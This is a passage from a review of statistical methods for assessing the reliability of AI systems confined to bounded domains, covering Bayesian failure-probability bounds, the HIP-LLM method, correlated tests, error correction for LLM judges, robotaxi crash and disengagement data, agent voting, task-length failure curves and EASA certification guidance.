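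Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many more failure-free demands a conservative assessment requires when prior evidence is weak. From the flat prior, they keep only the probability that the PFD falls in each of three ranges. The assessor then needs between about 39,000 and 52,000 failure-free demands instead of 4,602, depending on the ranges and on the number of future demands in the claim.

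One failure can also greatly increase the amount of testing required. A common response is to fix the fault and restart the count, treating the repaired software as new. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing. Under the flat prior, the same 99 percent claim then requires a total of 9,229 demands instead of 4,602. With conservative inference, if the only optimistic belief is that the software may be perfect, the first failure rules that out, and no later run of successes can justify the claim.

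Good prior evidence is harder to find for learning systems than for ordinary software, because code analysis and good development practice give less assurance about them. Records from an earlier version may help, though retraining could have introduced new failures. An operator with a newly trained model is probably nearer the top of the table than the bottom.

### HIP-LLM: combining tasks, usage and uncertain priors

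A language-model service also handles several kinds of task, with different failure rates and different amounts of test data. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues developed a method for this situation called HIP-LLM (Hierarchical Imprecise Probability for Large Language Models).

Testers first divide the service's work into domains and subdomains. For the phone company, billing might be a domain, with late fees and roaming charges as subdomains. They then record the number of successes C out of N tasks in each subdomain.

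Next, the method lets related subdomains inform one another. Each domain has an expected success rate μ and a strength ν, which expresses how closely its subdomains cluster around μ. For given values of both, the average estimate for a subdomain is

(C + μν) / (N + ν)

Suppose the assistant answers 18 of 20 roaming questions correctly, and results elsewhere in billing suggest a μ of 80 percent with a strength of 30. The estimate is (18 + 24)/50, or 84 percent, instead of the observed 90 percent. With thousands of roaming questions, the roaming results would outweigh those from the rest of billing.

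In the full method, μ and ν have their own prior distributions, and the assessor gives ranges instead of exact values for the parameters of those distributions. HIP-LLM repeats the calculation for many combinations within the ranges. The lowest and highest results form a band called a posterior envelope. In the roaming example, if μ ranged from 80 to 90 percent and ν from 30 to 100, the average estimate would lie between about 82 and 90 percent. With 1,800 successes in 2,000 tasks, it would lie between 89.5 and 90 percent.

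Finally, HIP-LLM weights each subdomain's result by its share of use and adds them up, first within domains and then across them. If the overall success rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. HIP-LLM averages this chance over the remaining uncertainty about p.

This last step assumes that tasks are independent draws from a fixed profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore limit the method to services that start each task in a fresh session, and exclude agents whose earlier actions affect later ones. They also treat domains as independent of each other, so failures in coding do not change the estimate for legal work. That assumption is questionable when one model does both, although assessors can group related domains.

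Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried HIP-LLM on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, using two coding tests and two reading tests. They had no usage records, so they weighted each test by its size, which gave coding 14.9 percent of the total weight and reading 85.1 percent.

The published results for GPT-4o are inconsistent. In the text, it ranks second of the four models, and every model has an expected success rate of about 80 to 87 percent on the next task. But applying the published weights to the published scores gives GPT-4o about 68 percent, the lowest of the four.

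A simulation with a known success rate of 58.6 percent allowed a better check of the method. In the smaller version, with 1,900 simulated tasks, HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 57.4 to 58.2 percent when it was given the correct usage weights. A simple model with a flat prior and no links between subdomains gave 57.8 percent, the midpoint of that range. In the larger version, two of HIP-LLM's three sets of central estimates fall outside their own 90 percent intervals, which is impossible, so we can't use those figures to decide which method is more accurate. The clear benefit of HIP-LLM is that it shows how much the estimate depends on the prior.

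The researchers also changed the definition of success on basic Python tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 47.1 percent when only its first attempt counted and 49.4 percent when any of three attempts could pass. In another test, they kept 300 reading tasks in one long session to study the effect of memory. They represented stronger memory effects by raising the assumed success rate from 91.5 to as much as 94.5 percent. Raising the rate shows how a change in one subdomain affects the total, but it doesn't measure how much information the testers lose when outcomes depend on one another.

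### How restricting use changes the estimate

GPT-4o scored 90.9 and 55.2 percent on the two reading tests, and these scores can illustrate the effect of a narrower domain. The model dates from 2024, so its scores serve here only as an arithmetic example. In this example, a service starts with an equal mix of the two kinds of task, and its operator then restricts the harder kind. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90 and 84 percent.

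| Easier / harder tasks | GPT-4o: failure probability | GPT-4o: ten successes in a row | Sonnet 4.5: failure probability | Sonnet 4.5: ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 27.0% | About 4% | 13.0% | About 25% |
| 90 / 10 | 12.7% | About 26% | 10.6% | About 33% |
| 100 / 0 | 9.1% | About 39% | 10.0% | About 35% |

Excluding the harder tasks cuts GPT-4o's failure probability by two-thirds, without any change to the model. It lowers Sonnet 4.5's much less, because that model's failures are spread more evenly across the tasks. The restriction also reverses the two models' ranking, so an operator who plans to restrict a service should compare models on the tasks it will still allow.

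The bottom row requires a perfect gate. If the gate lets through one in ten of the harder tasks, they will make up about 9 percent of accepted tasks, and GPT-4o's failure probability will be 12.3 percent. Even a perfect gate cannot reduce the failure probability below 9.1 percent, the failure rate on the easier test. To get below that, the operator would have to find a subset of the easier tasks on which the model fails less often, or improve the model.

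### When tests resemble one another

All these estimates become less certain if the tests are not independent. Suppose the phone company collects 2,000 responses by writing 100 billing questions and rewording each one 20 ways. If the assistant misunderstands a question about prorated charges, it will probably fail on several of its rewordings.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-class correlation ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. With m responses in each group, the effective sample size is

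n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the 2,000 responses carry about as much information as 417 independent ones. If none of them fails, the upper limit on the PFD is roughly 0.7 percent instead of 0.15 percent. Kaur cautions that using an effective sample size in the zero-failure formula is only an approximation and recommends a statistical model that represents the groups directly.

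More rewordings would hardly help. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size cannot exceed 100/0.2, or 500, however many rewordings the company tries. The company would learn much more from asking 2,000 different questions once each.

Real evaluations can lose even more information to correlation. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 2,400 answers to 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258, which reduced the effective sample size to 407. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, each underlying rule produced about 45 questions with an average correlation of about 0.9, so forty questions carried roughly as much information as one. In a rule-by-rule comparison of the leading models, none of the four closest pairs differed by a statistically significant amount.

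*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust automatically to how similar the results are within each group of related questions. If the answers in each group are either all right or all wrong, the group counts as one observation.

Assessors may not know how strongly their tests depend on one another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends conservative inference to this case. The assessor states how confident they are that the tests are independent or correlated, and the method finds the lowest confidence in the PFD limit that those beliefs allow. Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can make a large difference.

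### When the judge makes mistakes

An estimate also depends on someone recognizing failures. A test program can check whether a light came on, but a person or another language model usually has to judge whether the billing assistant gave a correct explanation. If the true failure rate is p, the judge catches a share s of the failures, and it wrongly flags a share f of the good answers, the measured rate will be

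p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the assistant fails in 1 percent of conversations, and the judge catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 2 percent of good answers. The measured failure rate is 2.9 percent, and more than two-thirds of the flagged answers are good.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for this by having people label a sample of answers, estimating s and f from that sample, and solving for p:

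p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

The correction works poorly when failures are rare, because a small error in f can be as large as p itself. If the company estimates f as 1.5 percent instead of 2, its corrected failure rate will be 1.6 percent. If it estimates 2.5 percent, the result will be 0.4 percent. To measure f to within half a percentage point, people would have to label about 3,100 good answers, which may be more than the test contains. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also finds that corrected estimates can become unstable when the human-labeled sample is small.

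For a very reliable assistant, it may be better to have people review every answer the judge flags. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures the judge missed. If the judge catches only 60 percent of failures, the company needs about 5,000 demands without a confirmed failure, instead of 2,995, to show that the PFD is below 1 in 1,000. It also has to measure the 60 percent figure on a collection of known failures similar to those the assistant will produce.

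Asking the same judge repeatedly adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from one model carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings. Using several judges may not solve the problem either. Zhao points out that agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share. Human judges also disagree and overlook errors, so Zhao recommends having experts audit some cases and including uncertainty about the judge in the final estimate.

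### A specimen claim for a billing assistant

In Zhao's customer-support example, the assistant can read a restricted account summary and the company's policy documents, but it cannot change an account. One demand is a complete billing-dispute conversation, which ends when the assistant answers, hands the customer to a person or reaches a turn limit, or when the customer gives up. The rules must specify which endings count as success.

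An error counts as a failure if it reaches severity 3 on a scale that the company defines beforehand. Examples are materially wrong billing advice, disclosing private account information and falsely telling a customer that the dispute is resolved. An awkward sentence would not count. To pass, the service must meet the threshold given earlier, a failure probability below 2.5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

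Zhao supposes that testing gives an estimated failure rate of 1.8 percent, with an upper 95 percent confidence limit of 2.9 percent. The company should not accept the service on this evidence, because the confidence limit is above 2.5 percent even though the estimate is below it. The evidence does not show that the service is too unreliable either, because the true rate may well be below 2.5 percent.

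Twelve failures in 670 independent conversations would produce about these figures. If the company tested 1,400 conversations and found 25 failures, the estimate would still be 1.8 percent, but the upper limit would fall just below 2.5 percent and the service would pass. If the conversations were as similar to one another as the reworded billing questions, the company would need about 6,700 of them. Errors by the judge and uncertainty about the mix of customers would raise the required number further.

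## Do conventional reliability models fit AI systems in bounded operation?

The calculation for the billing assistant treated conversations as independent and the failure rate as constant. If real failures cluster, or become more likely as a job goes on, the result can be misleading even when the arithmetic is correct. Researchers have checked these assumptions against records from test vehicles, robotaxis, language-model agents and image classifiers. The domains range from loose (any public road in California) to tight (nine saved web pages).

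### Disengagements of test vehicles

California requires companies that test self-driving cars with a person at the wheel to report every disengagement. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves autonomous mode because the technology fails or the driver has to take over for safety. The companies also report each car's monthly mileage, so analysts can calculate disengagements per mile. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes a public repository that includes a cleaned copy of these records.

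Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, modeled 479 disengagements by 482 cars from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. They assumed that car i disengages on day t at a rate of

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) · xᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is the car's mileage that day and λ₀(t) is the company's rate per mile, which may change as the technology improves. They tried three standard growth curves from software engineering for λ₀, along with a more flexible curve. All three standard curves were statistically acceptable for Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, but they fitted Pony AI poorly. Hong, Min and colleagues concluded that reliability was improving overall. They estimated that Waymo's rate fell from nearly 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles to about 0.05.

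Pan and colleagues reanalyzed the same events by company and month, assuming that the rate changed by a steady percentage. In the table, an excess variation of 1 means that the monthly counts varied around the trend as much as a Poisson model predicts. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Excess variation | Monthly change in rate (95% interval) |
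|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% (−5.1% to +1.0%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% (−9.1% to −4.7%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% (−3.6% to +5.5%) |

In a Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its mean. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, so its counts should have had a standard deviation of about three. The actual variance was about twice the mean, giving a standard deviation of about 4.3. Ignoring this extra variance makes a trend look more certain than it is. Waymo's improvement was 1.9 standard errors from zero under the Poisson model, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and only 1.3 after correcting for the extra variance. The correction did not change the estimate, which implies a drop of about 40 percent over two years. But the data are also consistent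 with no improvement, and Pan and colleagues advise continued monitoring instead of a report of progress.

The correction widens the intervals but doesn't explain the extra variation. Hong, Min and colleagues found almost no difference between cars from the same company once they allowed for mileage. The extra variation at Waymo therefore probably came from something that affected many cars at once, such as a software release or a change of routes. At Pony AI, two cars with very low mileage accounted for every disengagement in the first 200 days.

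These companies were changing their software and could drive on almost any public road, so the models' poor fit is not evidence against bounded operation. A shuttle running frozen software on one loop would have no new releases or routes to cause such swings, though weather and the school calendar still might.

Disengagement counts are also a poor substitute for crash counts. A cautious test driver may take over when the car would have driven safely, while an inattentive one may not react to a dangerous maneuver, which then goes unrecorded. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the reports omit the type of road, and that a company may change the threshold at which its cars hand over control. A company could therefore lower its disengagement rate by moving its tests to quiet highways, without improving its cars.

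### Crash rates of driverless cars

Analysts of driverless service count crashes rather than handovers to a driver, because the car has no driver. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* is an independent study from a research institute funded by US insurers. It covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a driver inside their service areas in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 through 2024. It compares them with the about 222 billion miles that everyone else drove in the same places in the same years.

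Self-driving companies report even trivial bumps, which human drivers often do not. The researchers therefore read reports of 736 crashes and estimated that 22 percent were serious enough that a driver would have had to report them to the police. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of these, 64 of them without a driver. Those 64 amount to about 1.3 crashes per million driverless miles, 68 percent below the human rate.

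Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. If the count of 64 crashes follows a Poisson model and the human rate is exact, the 95 percent interval for the reduction is roughly 59 to 75 percent. If crash counts vary twice as much as a Poisson model predicts, as Waymo's disengagements did, the interval widens only to about 55 to 77 percent.

The comparison depends on the researchers' judgment of which crashes were reportable. It overstates Waymo's advantage if they were too lenient, and understates it if human drivers failed to report some of their own crashes. The result also varies by city. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) puts Waymo's rate below the human rate by 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, and notes that inconsistent reporting may explain part of the difference. Benzinga's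 *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than the human rate. The overall figure is therefore an average over one mix of cities and does not predict the rate in a new city.

Waymo's own analyses cover more miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) uses 56.7 million driverless miles and builds human benchmarks for eleven crash types from state mileage figures and police-reported crashes. Waymo has since published figures through June 2026, when its driverless total stood at 271.3 million miles. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault and sets them against those expected of an average human driver over the same distance in the same areas.

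None of these rates isolates the effect of the ODD. Human drivers are allowed to drive in storms, and if they drove more of their miles in bad weather or on harder roads, part of the gap reflects the difference in operational profile. Waymo also updated its software during these years, so its rate averages over many configurations.

A crash rate also leaves out failures that don't cause a collision, such as those of the three cars that entered closed freeway lanes in November 2026. And the 50 million miles are too few to give a good estimate of how often the worst crashes happen. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the rule of three would only put the death rate below about six per 100 million miles, while the rate for US drivers is a little over one.

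### Three agents that vote

Engineers often run several copies of a component and take a majority vote. If three copies each fail independently on 10 percent of demands, two or more will fail on only 2.8 percent. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on language-model agents with a very narrow task. Each agent read a saved page from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for one substance. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list matched the agency's record.

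The researchers used three models: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Each model read pages for nine substances ten times. Two of the substances had a single hazard statement and seven had several, and the researchers assumed that substances with several would make up 80 percent of real use. They used HIP-LLM to estimate a range for each agent's probability of failure on demand (PFD), then combined the three ranges using the voting rule.

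| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | PFD range | Chance of ten correct in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% | 69–99.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% | 26–42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% | 0.9–1.6% |
| Vote, calculated from the three agents | | | 3.6–6.2% | 53–70% |
| Vote, estimated from the voted answers | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% | 60–89% |

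Voting protected the system from its weakest agent but did not clearly beat the best one, because two poor agents can outvote a good one. Suppose the two weaker agents fail independently on 10 and 43 percent of demands, about their rates on the harder pages. Both then fail on about 4.3 percent of demands, so if the best agent never fails, voting does worse than the best agent alone. Voting helps only if the best agent fails on more than about 8 percent of demands.

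The vote can also fail by itself, for example because of a bug in the software that merges the lists. If this happens with probability v, and at least two agents fail together with probability Φ, the system fails with probability

v + (1 − v)Φ

so no number of extra agents can bring it below v. With v at 5 percent, the calculated range rises to 8.3–10.8 percent, and the vote no longer clearly beats even the middle agent. A shared cause of failure mattered less in this calculation, since the method limits it to the failure rate of the best agent, which rarely failed.

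Tunctürk and colleagues checked their calculation against the voted answers. The two ranges overlap, but both come from the same runs, so this tests whether the calculation is consistent, not whether it predicts new failures. The overlap is also weaker evidence for independence than it looks. If failures were independent, Gemini and Qwen should have failed together on about three runs with several statements, and they never did. But all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. With seven substances, Gemini's one would fall outside Qwen's three by chance four times in seven.

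The repeated runs also make the evidence look stronger than it is. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the range became 0.4–33.5 percent for GPT-5-mini and 4.8–40.7 percent for the vote. These ranges are far too wide to tell the two apart. The original ranges reflect only uncertainty about the prior and leave out the error that comes from a small sample. The nine substances were also not selected at random.

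The vote failed only once, under a condition the calculation did not cover. A server error removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining agents had to agree, and Qwen omitted a statement. Testing the agents separately could not have exposed this failure.

### Does an agent's success fall exponentially with task length?

If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, its chance of completing a task of length t is

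S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is its half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the constant failure rate of conventional engineering, and it would be very useful to an operator. An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes would succeed 90 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes and 99 percent of the time on tasks of about 52 seconds, so the operator could choose a maximum length for any target.

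In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed this model for a suite of 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, from the evaluation organization METR. A task's length is the time a person needs to complete it. Exponential curves fitted the results about as well as METR's own curves, which have one more parameter. Ord did not test the fit formally and presented the result as suggestive.

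The model also predicts that the longest tasks an agent completes 80 percent of the time should be about 32 percent as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data, the lengths were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper, reports that the 80 percent lengths were generally four to six times shorter than the 50 percent lengths, or 17 to 25 percent as long. Success therefore declined more slowly with length than an exponential curve predicts, with more failures than expected on short tasks and fewer on long ones.

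Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. Average success was 76.3 percent on tasks that take a person up to 5 minutes, 59.8 percent at 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5 percent at 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1 percent on longer tasks. They say the decline is faster than exponential because errors tend to lead to more errors.

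Their published results do not support this as a general claim. They assume that a task of 30 minutes to 2 hours has about four times as many steps as a short one, so a model's success rate on it should be its short-task rate raised to the fourth power. They cite Qwen3 30B, which scored 22.2 percent against a predicted 33.0 percent. But eight of the ten models did better than predicted. Averaged over all ten, the predicted rate is about 46 percent, below the observed 50.5 percent. The slight rise in success on the longest tasks also does not fit an exponential decline.

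The effect of task length also depended heavily on the kind of work. From the shortest tasks to the longest, a score that gives partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person an hour may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length may need 15 to 25. Human minutes therefore seem a poor measure of an agent's exposure to failure. Hong and colleagues suggest measuring an algorithm's use by how many times a system calls it. An operator who limits an agent to document processing may gain little from also limiting task length.

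Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls during a task if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord now writes that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that it declines as a task goes on. The choice of curve matters most for an operator who needs high reliability. If κ is 0.7, the agent that succeeds half the time at 60 minutes reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about 8.5 seconds, instead of 52.

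### What the curves cannot show

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) shows that curves like these cannot establish a falling failure rate, because each point averages over tasks of varying difficulty. For example, half of the tasks might have a constant failure rate of 0.01 per minute and the other half a constant rate of 0.1.

| Task length | Success, easy tasks | Success, hard tasks | Average | Prediction from the 10-minute average |
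|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90% | 37% | 64% | 64% |
| 20 minutes | 82% | 14% | 48% | 41% |
| 40 minutes | 67% | 2% | 34% | 16% |

The average is better than predicted, although neither failure rate ever falls. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Ruiqi Zhao proves that a mixture of constant failure rates could produce any Weibull curve with κ of at most 1, as well as METR's curves if the 80 percent length is at most a quarter of the 50 percent length. The same curves could even come from tasks on which the failure rate rises.

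Running each task twice gives more information. If each task has a constant failure rate, the chance that two ten-minute runs both succeed equals the chance that one twenty-minute run succeeds, because the total risk is the same. This holds however much the rate varies between tasks. In the example, both chances average 48 percent across tasks.

Ruiqi Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task. For the median leading model in the newer of two data sets, two runs of a task carried as much risk as one run of a task only about 1.4 times as long, which suggests that risk grows faster than task length. The 95 percent intervals ruled out a constant failure rate for nine of the ten leading models in that set, but for none of them when the analysis included only tasks whose human completion times were measured rather than estimated.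 The test also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that long tasks are no harder, minute for minute, than short ones.

Controlled experiments showed that that last assumption can fail. The task was a chain of simple calculations, in which each step multiplies the previous result by a number from one list and adds a number from another. The 24-step version was exactly the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. In three repeats with new chains, the difference was between 9.5 and 14 percentage points. The drop was larger for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

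Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists explained about half of the effect. The failure rate also rose within a run, at least for some chains. If every chain's failure rate were constant or falling, the share of runs that complete all 48 steps would be at least the average, across chains, of the squared probability of completing 24 steps. In the first experiment, the share was about 50 percentage points below that average.

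For this task at least, the failure rate is not constant, even with a frozen model and a tightly specified input. The task is artificial, and the pattern may differ for agents that write software, which can test their work and correct mistakes. Still, an operator who wants to limit an agent to ten-minute tasks should test it on ten-minute tasks instead of extrapolating from results on hour-long tasks.

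### Stress tests and spreading errors

Researchers have also tried accelerated testing on learning systems. A manufacturer who tests a component at high temperature can use a known relationship between heat and wear to convert the result to room temperature.

Pan and colleagues summarize a study by Faddi and colleagues (2025) that used deliberate attacks on images in place of heat. Faddi and colleagues trained a small network to classify CIFAR-10 images and altered the images with two standard attacks, each at several strengths. They counted misclassifications while retraining the network and fitted reliability growth models to the counts. The models tracked the discovery of errors better when they included the type and strength of the attack and the learning rate. Accuracy sometimes fell and then recovered as training continued.

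This supports using growth models to describe how a classifier responds to a planned stress. But nobody has a law that relates errors under attack to errors on ordinary photographs, as the manufacturer has for heat, so the results can't be converted into an error rate for ordinary use. A classifier that fails on 30 percent of attacked images might fail on 1 percent of ordinary ones or on 5 percent. The network also changed throughout, so the results describe repair rather than the reliability of a fixed configuration.

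The other study in the summary, by Fenglian Pan and colleagues (2024), tested whether the parts of a vehicle's perception system fail independently. They used a simulator to inject errors into three modules: one that finds objects in flat images, one that places them in three dimensions, and one that works out where the car is. Because they had injected the errors themselves, they knew where each one started. In their model, each module has an error rate with two parts:

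error rate = its own baseline + the extra rate triggered by recent errors in other modules

Models that treated each module separately fitted worse than this one. Suppose the flat-image module makes two errors an hour, each of which triggers an average of half an error in the three-dimensional module, which also makes one error an hour on its own. A separate model of the three-dimensional module can correctly estimate its total rate of two errors an hour. But it would not show that half of them arrive just after the other module has failed, when the car has the least correct information to fall back on. It also would not show that halving the flat-image module's errors would cut the three-dimensional module's errors by a quarter.

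These modules still depend on each other in a narrower domain, because the connections between them are part of the design. Even on a single loop, engineers would need to keep the term for triggered errors and estimate it from data. The simulation gives no rates for real roads, because the researchers chose how often to inject errors.

### One system with and without its bounds

None of these studies measured one frozen system in open use and then again when confined to an ODD. Two experiments come fairly close. On the landing images that Dario and colleagues used, adding an ODD monitor barely lowered the detector's error rate. In Ruiqi Zhao's experiments, a limit of 24 steps, which is a kind of bound, improved results on identical work. When the model received the second half of a chain as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate in that half also fell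 to that of a short task. In practice, an operator would need a way to check the intermediate value before passing it on.

Both experiments measured how often the system failed, but they did not test whether a conventional model predicts failures better inside the bounds than outside. Restricting a system to easy cases can lower its failure rate while the remaining failures stay just as clustered. The estimated failure rate would then be lower but no more trustworthy.

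Comparisons between systems cannot isolate the effect of the bounds. Waymo's robotaxis differ from the 2019 test cars in their sensors, software, roads and bounds, and any of these could explain their low crash rate. The agents that read chemical pages had a far narrower task than METR's agents, but they also ran on different models.

The phone company could fairly easily test whether bounding makes the conventional model fit the billing assistant better. It could freeze one configuration and draw two random samples of conversations, one from everything customers ask and one from what the ODD allows. To detect a drop in the failure rate from 2 percent to 1 percent with 80 percent probability, it would need about 2,300 independent conversations in each sample. It could then estimate a failure rate from half of each sample, predict the number of failures in the other half, and repeat this over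 several months. If bounding improves the fit, the monthly counts inside the ODD should stay closer to their predictions than the counts from open use, relative to the variation the model predicts.

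## What do regulators and certifiers require of a bounded domain?

The phone company can run that comparison at any time, but a regulator usually has to decide without one whether a system may enter service. Regulators in aviation, road transport and medicine ask developers to declare where a system will work, show that it works there, and keep monitoring it afterward. They differ in how much weight they give to a measured failure probability, to evidence about the development process, and to conventional safeguards around the learned component.

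### Aviation: frozen models in less critical roles

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has published non-binding guidance on machine learning in a concept paper (second issue, March 2024). The guidance covers only models that are frozen at the time of approval, which excludes systems that keep learning in service. A person must also be able to intervene. The guidance applies to AI that advises people and to AI that acts by itself under supervision, such as an automatic landing that the pilot can break off. The UK's military aviation regulator similarly recommends that early learned models stay fixed and operate within a defined operational design domain (MAA, 2025).

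EASA requires applicants to declare the conditions for the whole system, which it calls the "operational domain", and the more detailed conditions for the machine-learning component. It uses "ODD" only for the second, but both are ODDs in the sense used for the hospital shuttle and its pedestrian detector. The declaration should include limits that depend on one another, and the applicant should describe scenarios in which the system performs worse than expected.

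For conventional airborne equipment, engineers calculate failure probabilities for the hardware but not for the software, and rely on a disciplined development process to keep design errors rare. For learned components, EASA extends this process and calls it "learning assurance". If the safety assessment is quantitative, the performance results for a learned component should also give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation.

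EASA also limits how much can depend on that number. Assurance levels for airborne equipment run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B. Its guidance for large aircraft allows a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours and a "major" failure, the kind associated with level C, once in 100,000. Testing cannot realistically demonstrate the rate for catastrophic failures, but demonstrating the rate for major failures would take 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each could complete in a year.

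The system must also detect inputs outside the component's ODD and keep operating safely when they occur. EASA notes that detection can be fairly simple for a few numerical inputs but is much harder for images or language, for which it suggests an out-of-distribution detector. The monitors that Dario and colleagues tried on landing images would not have met this requirement in practice.

### One requirement, from text to evidence

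In DM-08, EASA expects "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", with the necessary completeness and representativeness. The collision-avoidance system that Stefani and colleagues studied can illustrate what an applicant might supply to meet this and related expectations.

| What EASA's guidance asks for | Possible evidence for the collision-avoidance system |
|---|---|
| A declared domain | Ranges for altitude difference, vertical speeds and time to closest approach, with the links between them |
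| Test data that cover it | A list of cells, the number of tests in each, and new tests for the empty ones |
| A conservative failure probability | The rate of wrong advice, plus a margin for unseen data |
| Study of regions with high error | A map of the weak cells, with a tighter limit or backup logic for each |
| Protection outside the domain | A check on every input, and a switch to conventional logic when the check fails |

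The declared domain has to match the tests. An applicant who used the researchers' grid of 76,416 cells, in which the other aircraft always flies level, would have to either add cells for climbing and descending aircraft or exclude those aircraft from the ODD, which would make the system far less useful.

One test per cell would require 76,416 tests. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate in each cell is below 1 in 100 would require 299 failure-free tests per cell, or about 23 million in total. Either plan could be said to cover the ODD, and EASA's guidance does not settle which is enough. An earlier study by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace divided an ODD into subspaces and checked that each contained enough examples, but Stefani and colleagues point out that it left the size of the subspaces open and relied on visual inspection to judge the result. An applicant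 who wants to drop very unlikely cells would need the authority's agreement.

EASA cautions that the estimated failure probability is an average. Suppose the system gives wrong advice in 0.8 percent of the cases used to develop it, and a statistical bound allows for up to 0.4 percentage points more on unseen cases, giving a conservative estimate of 1.2 percent. A system that always fails in 12 of 1,000 equally common cells, and never in the others, also has an average error of 1.2 percent, but an aircraft that enters one of the 12 will certainly get wrong advice. The applicant therefore needs the map of weak cells as well as the average.

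Researchers who have tried to apply the guidance say it lacks methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives without explaining which tools would meet them, and proposes its own processes for specifying the two domains. Christensen and colleagues add that experts' descriptions of an ODD are often incomplete, which conflicts with certification requirements.

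### Aviation rules still in progress

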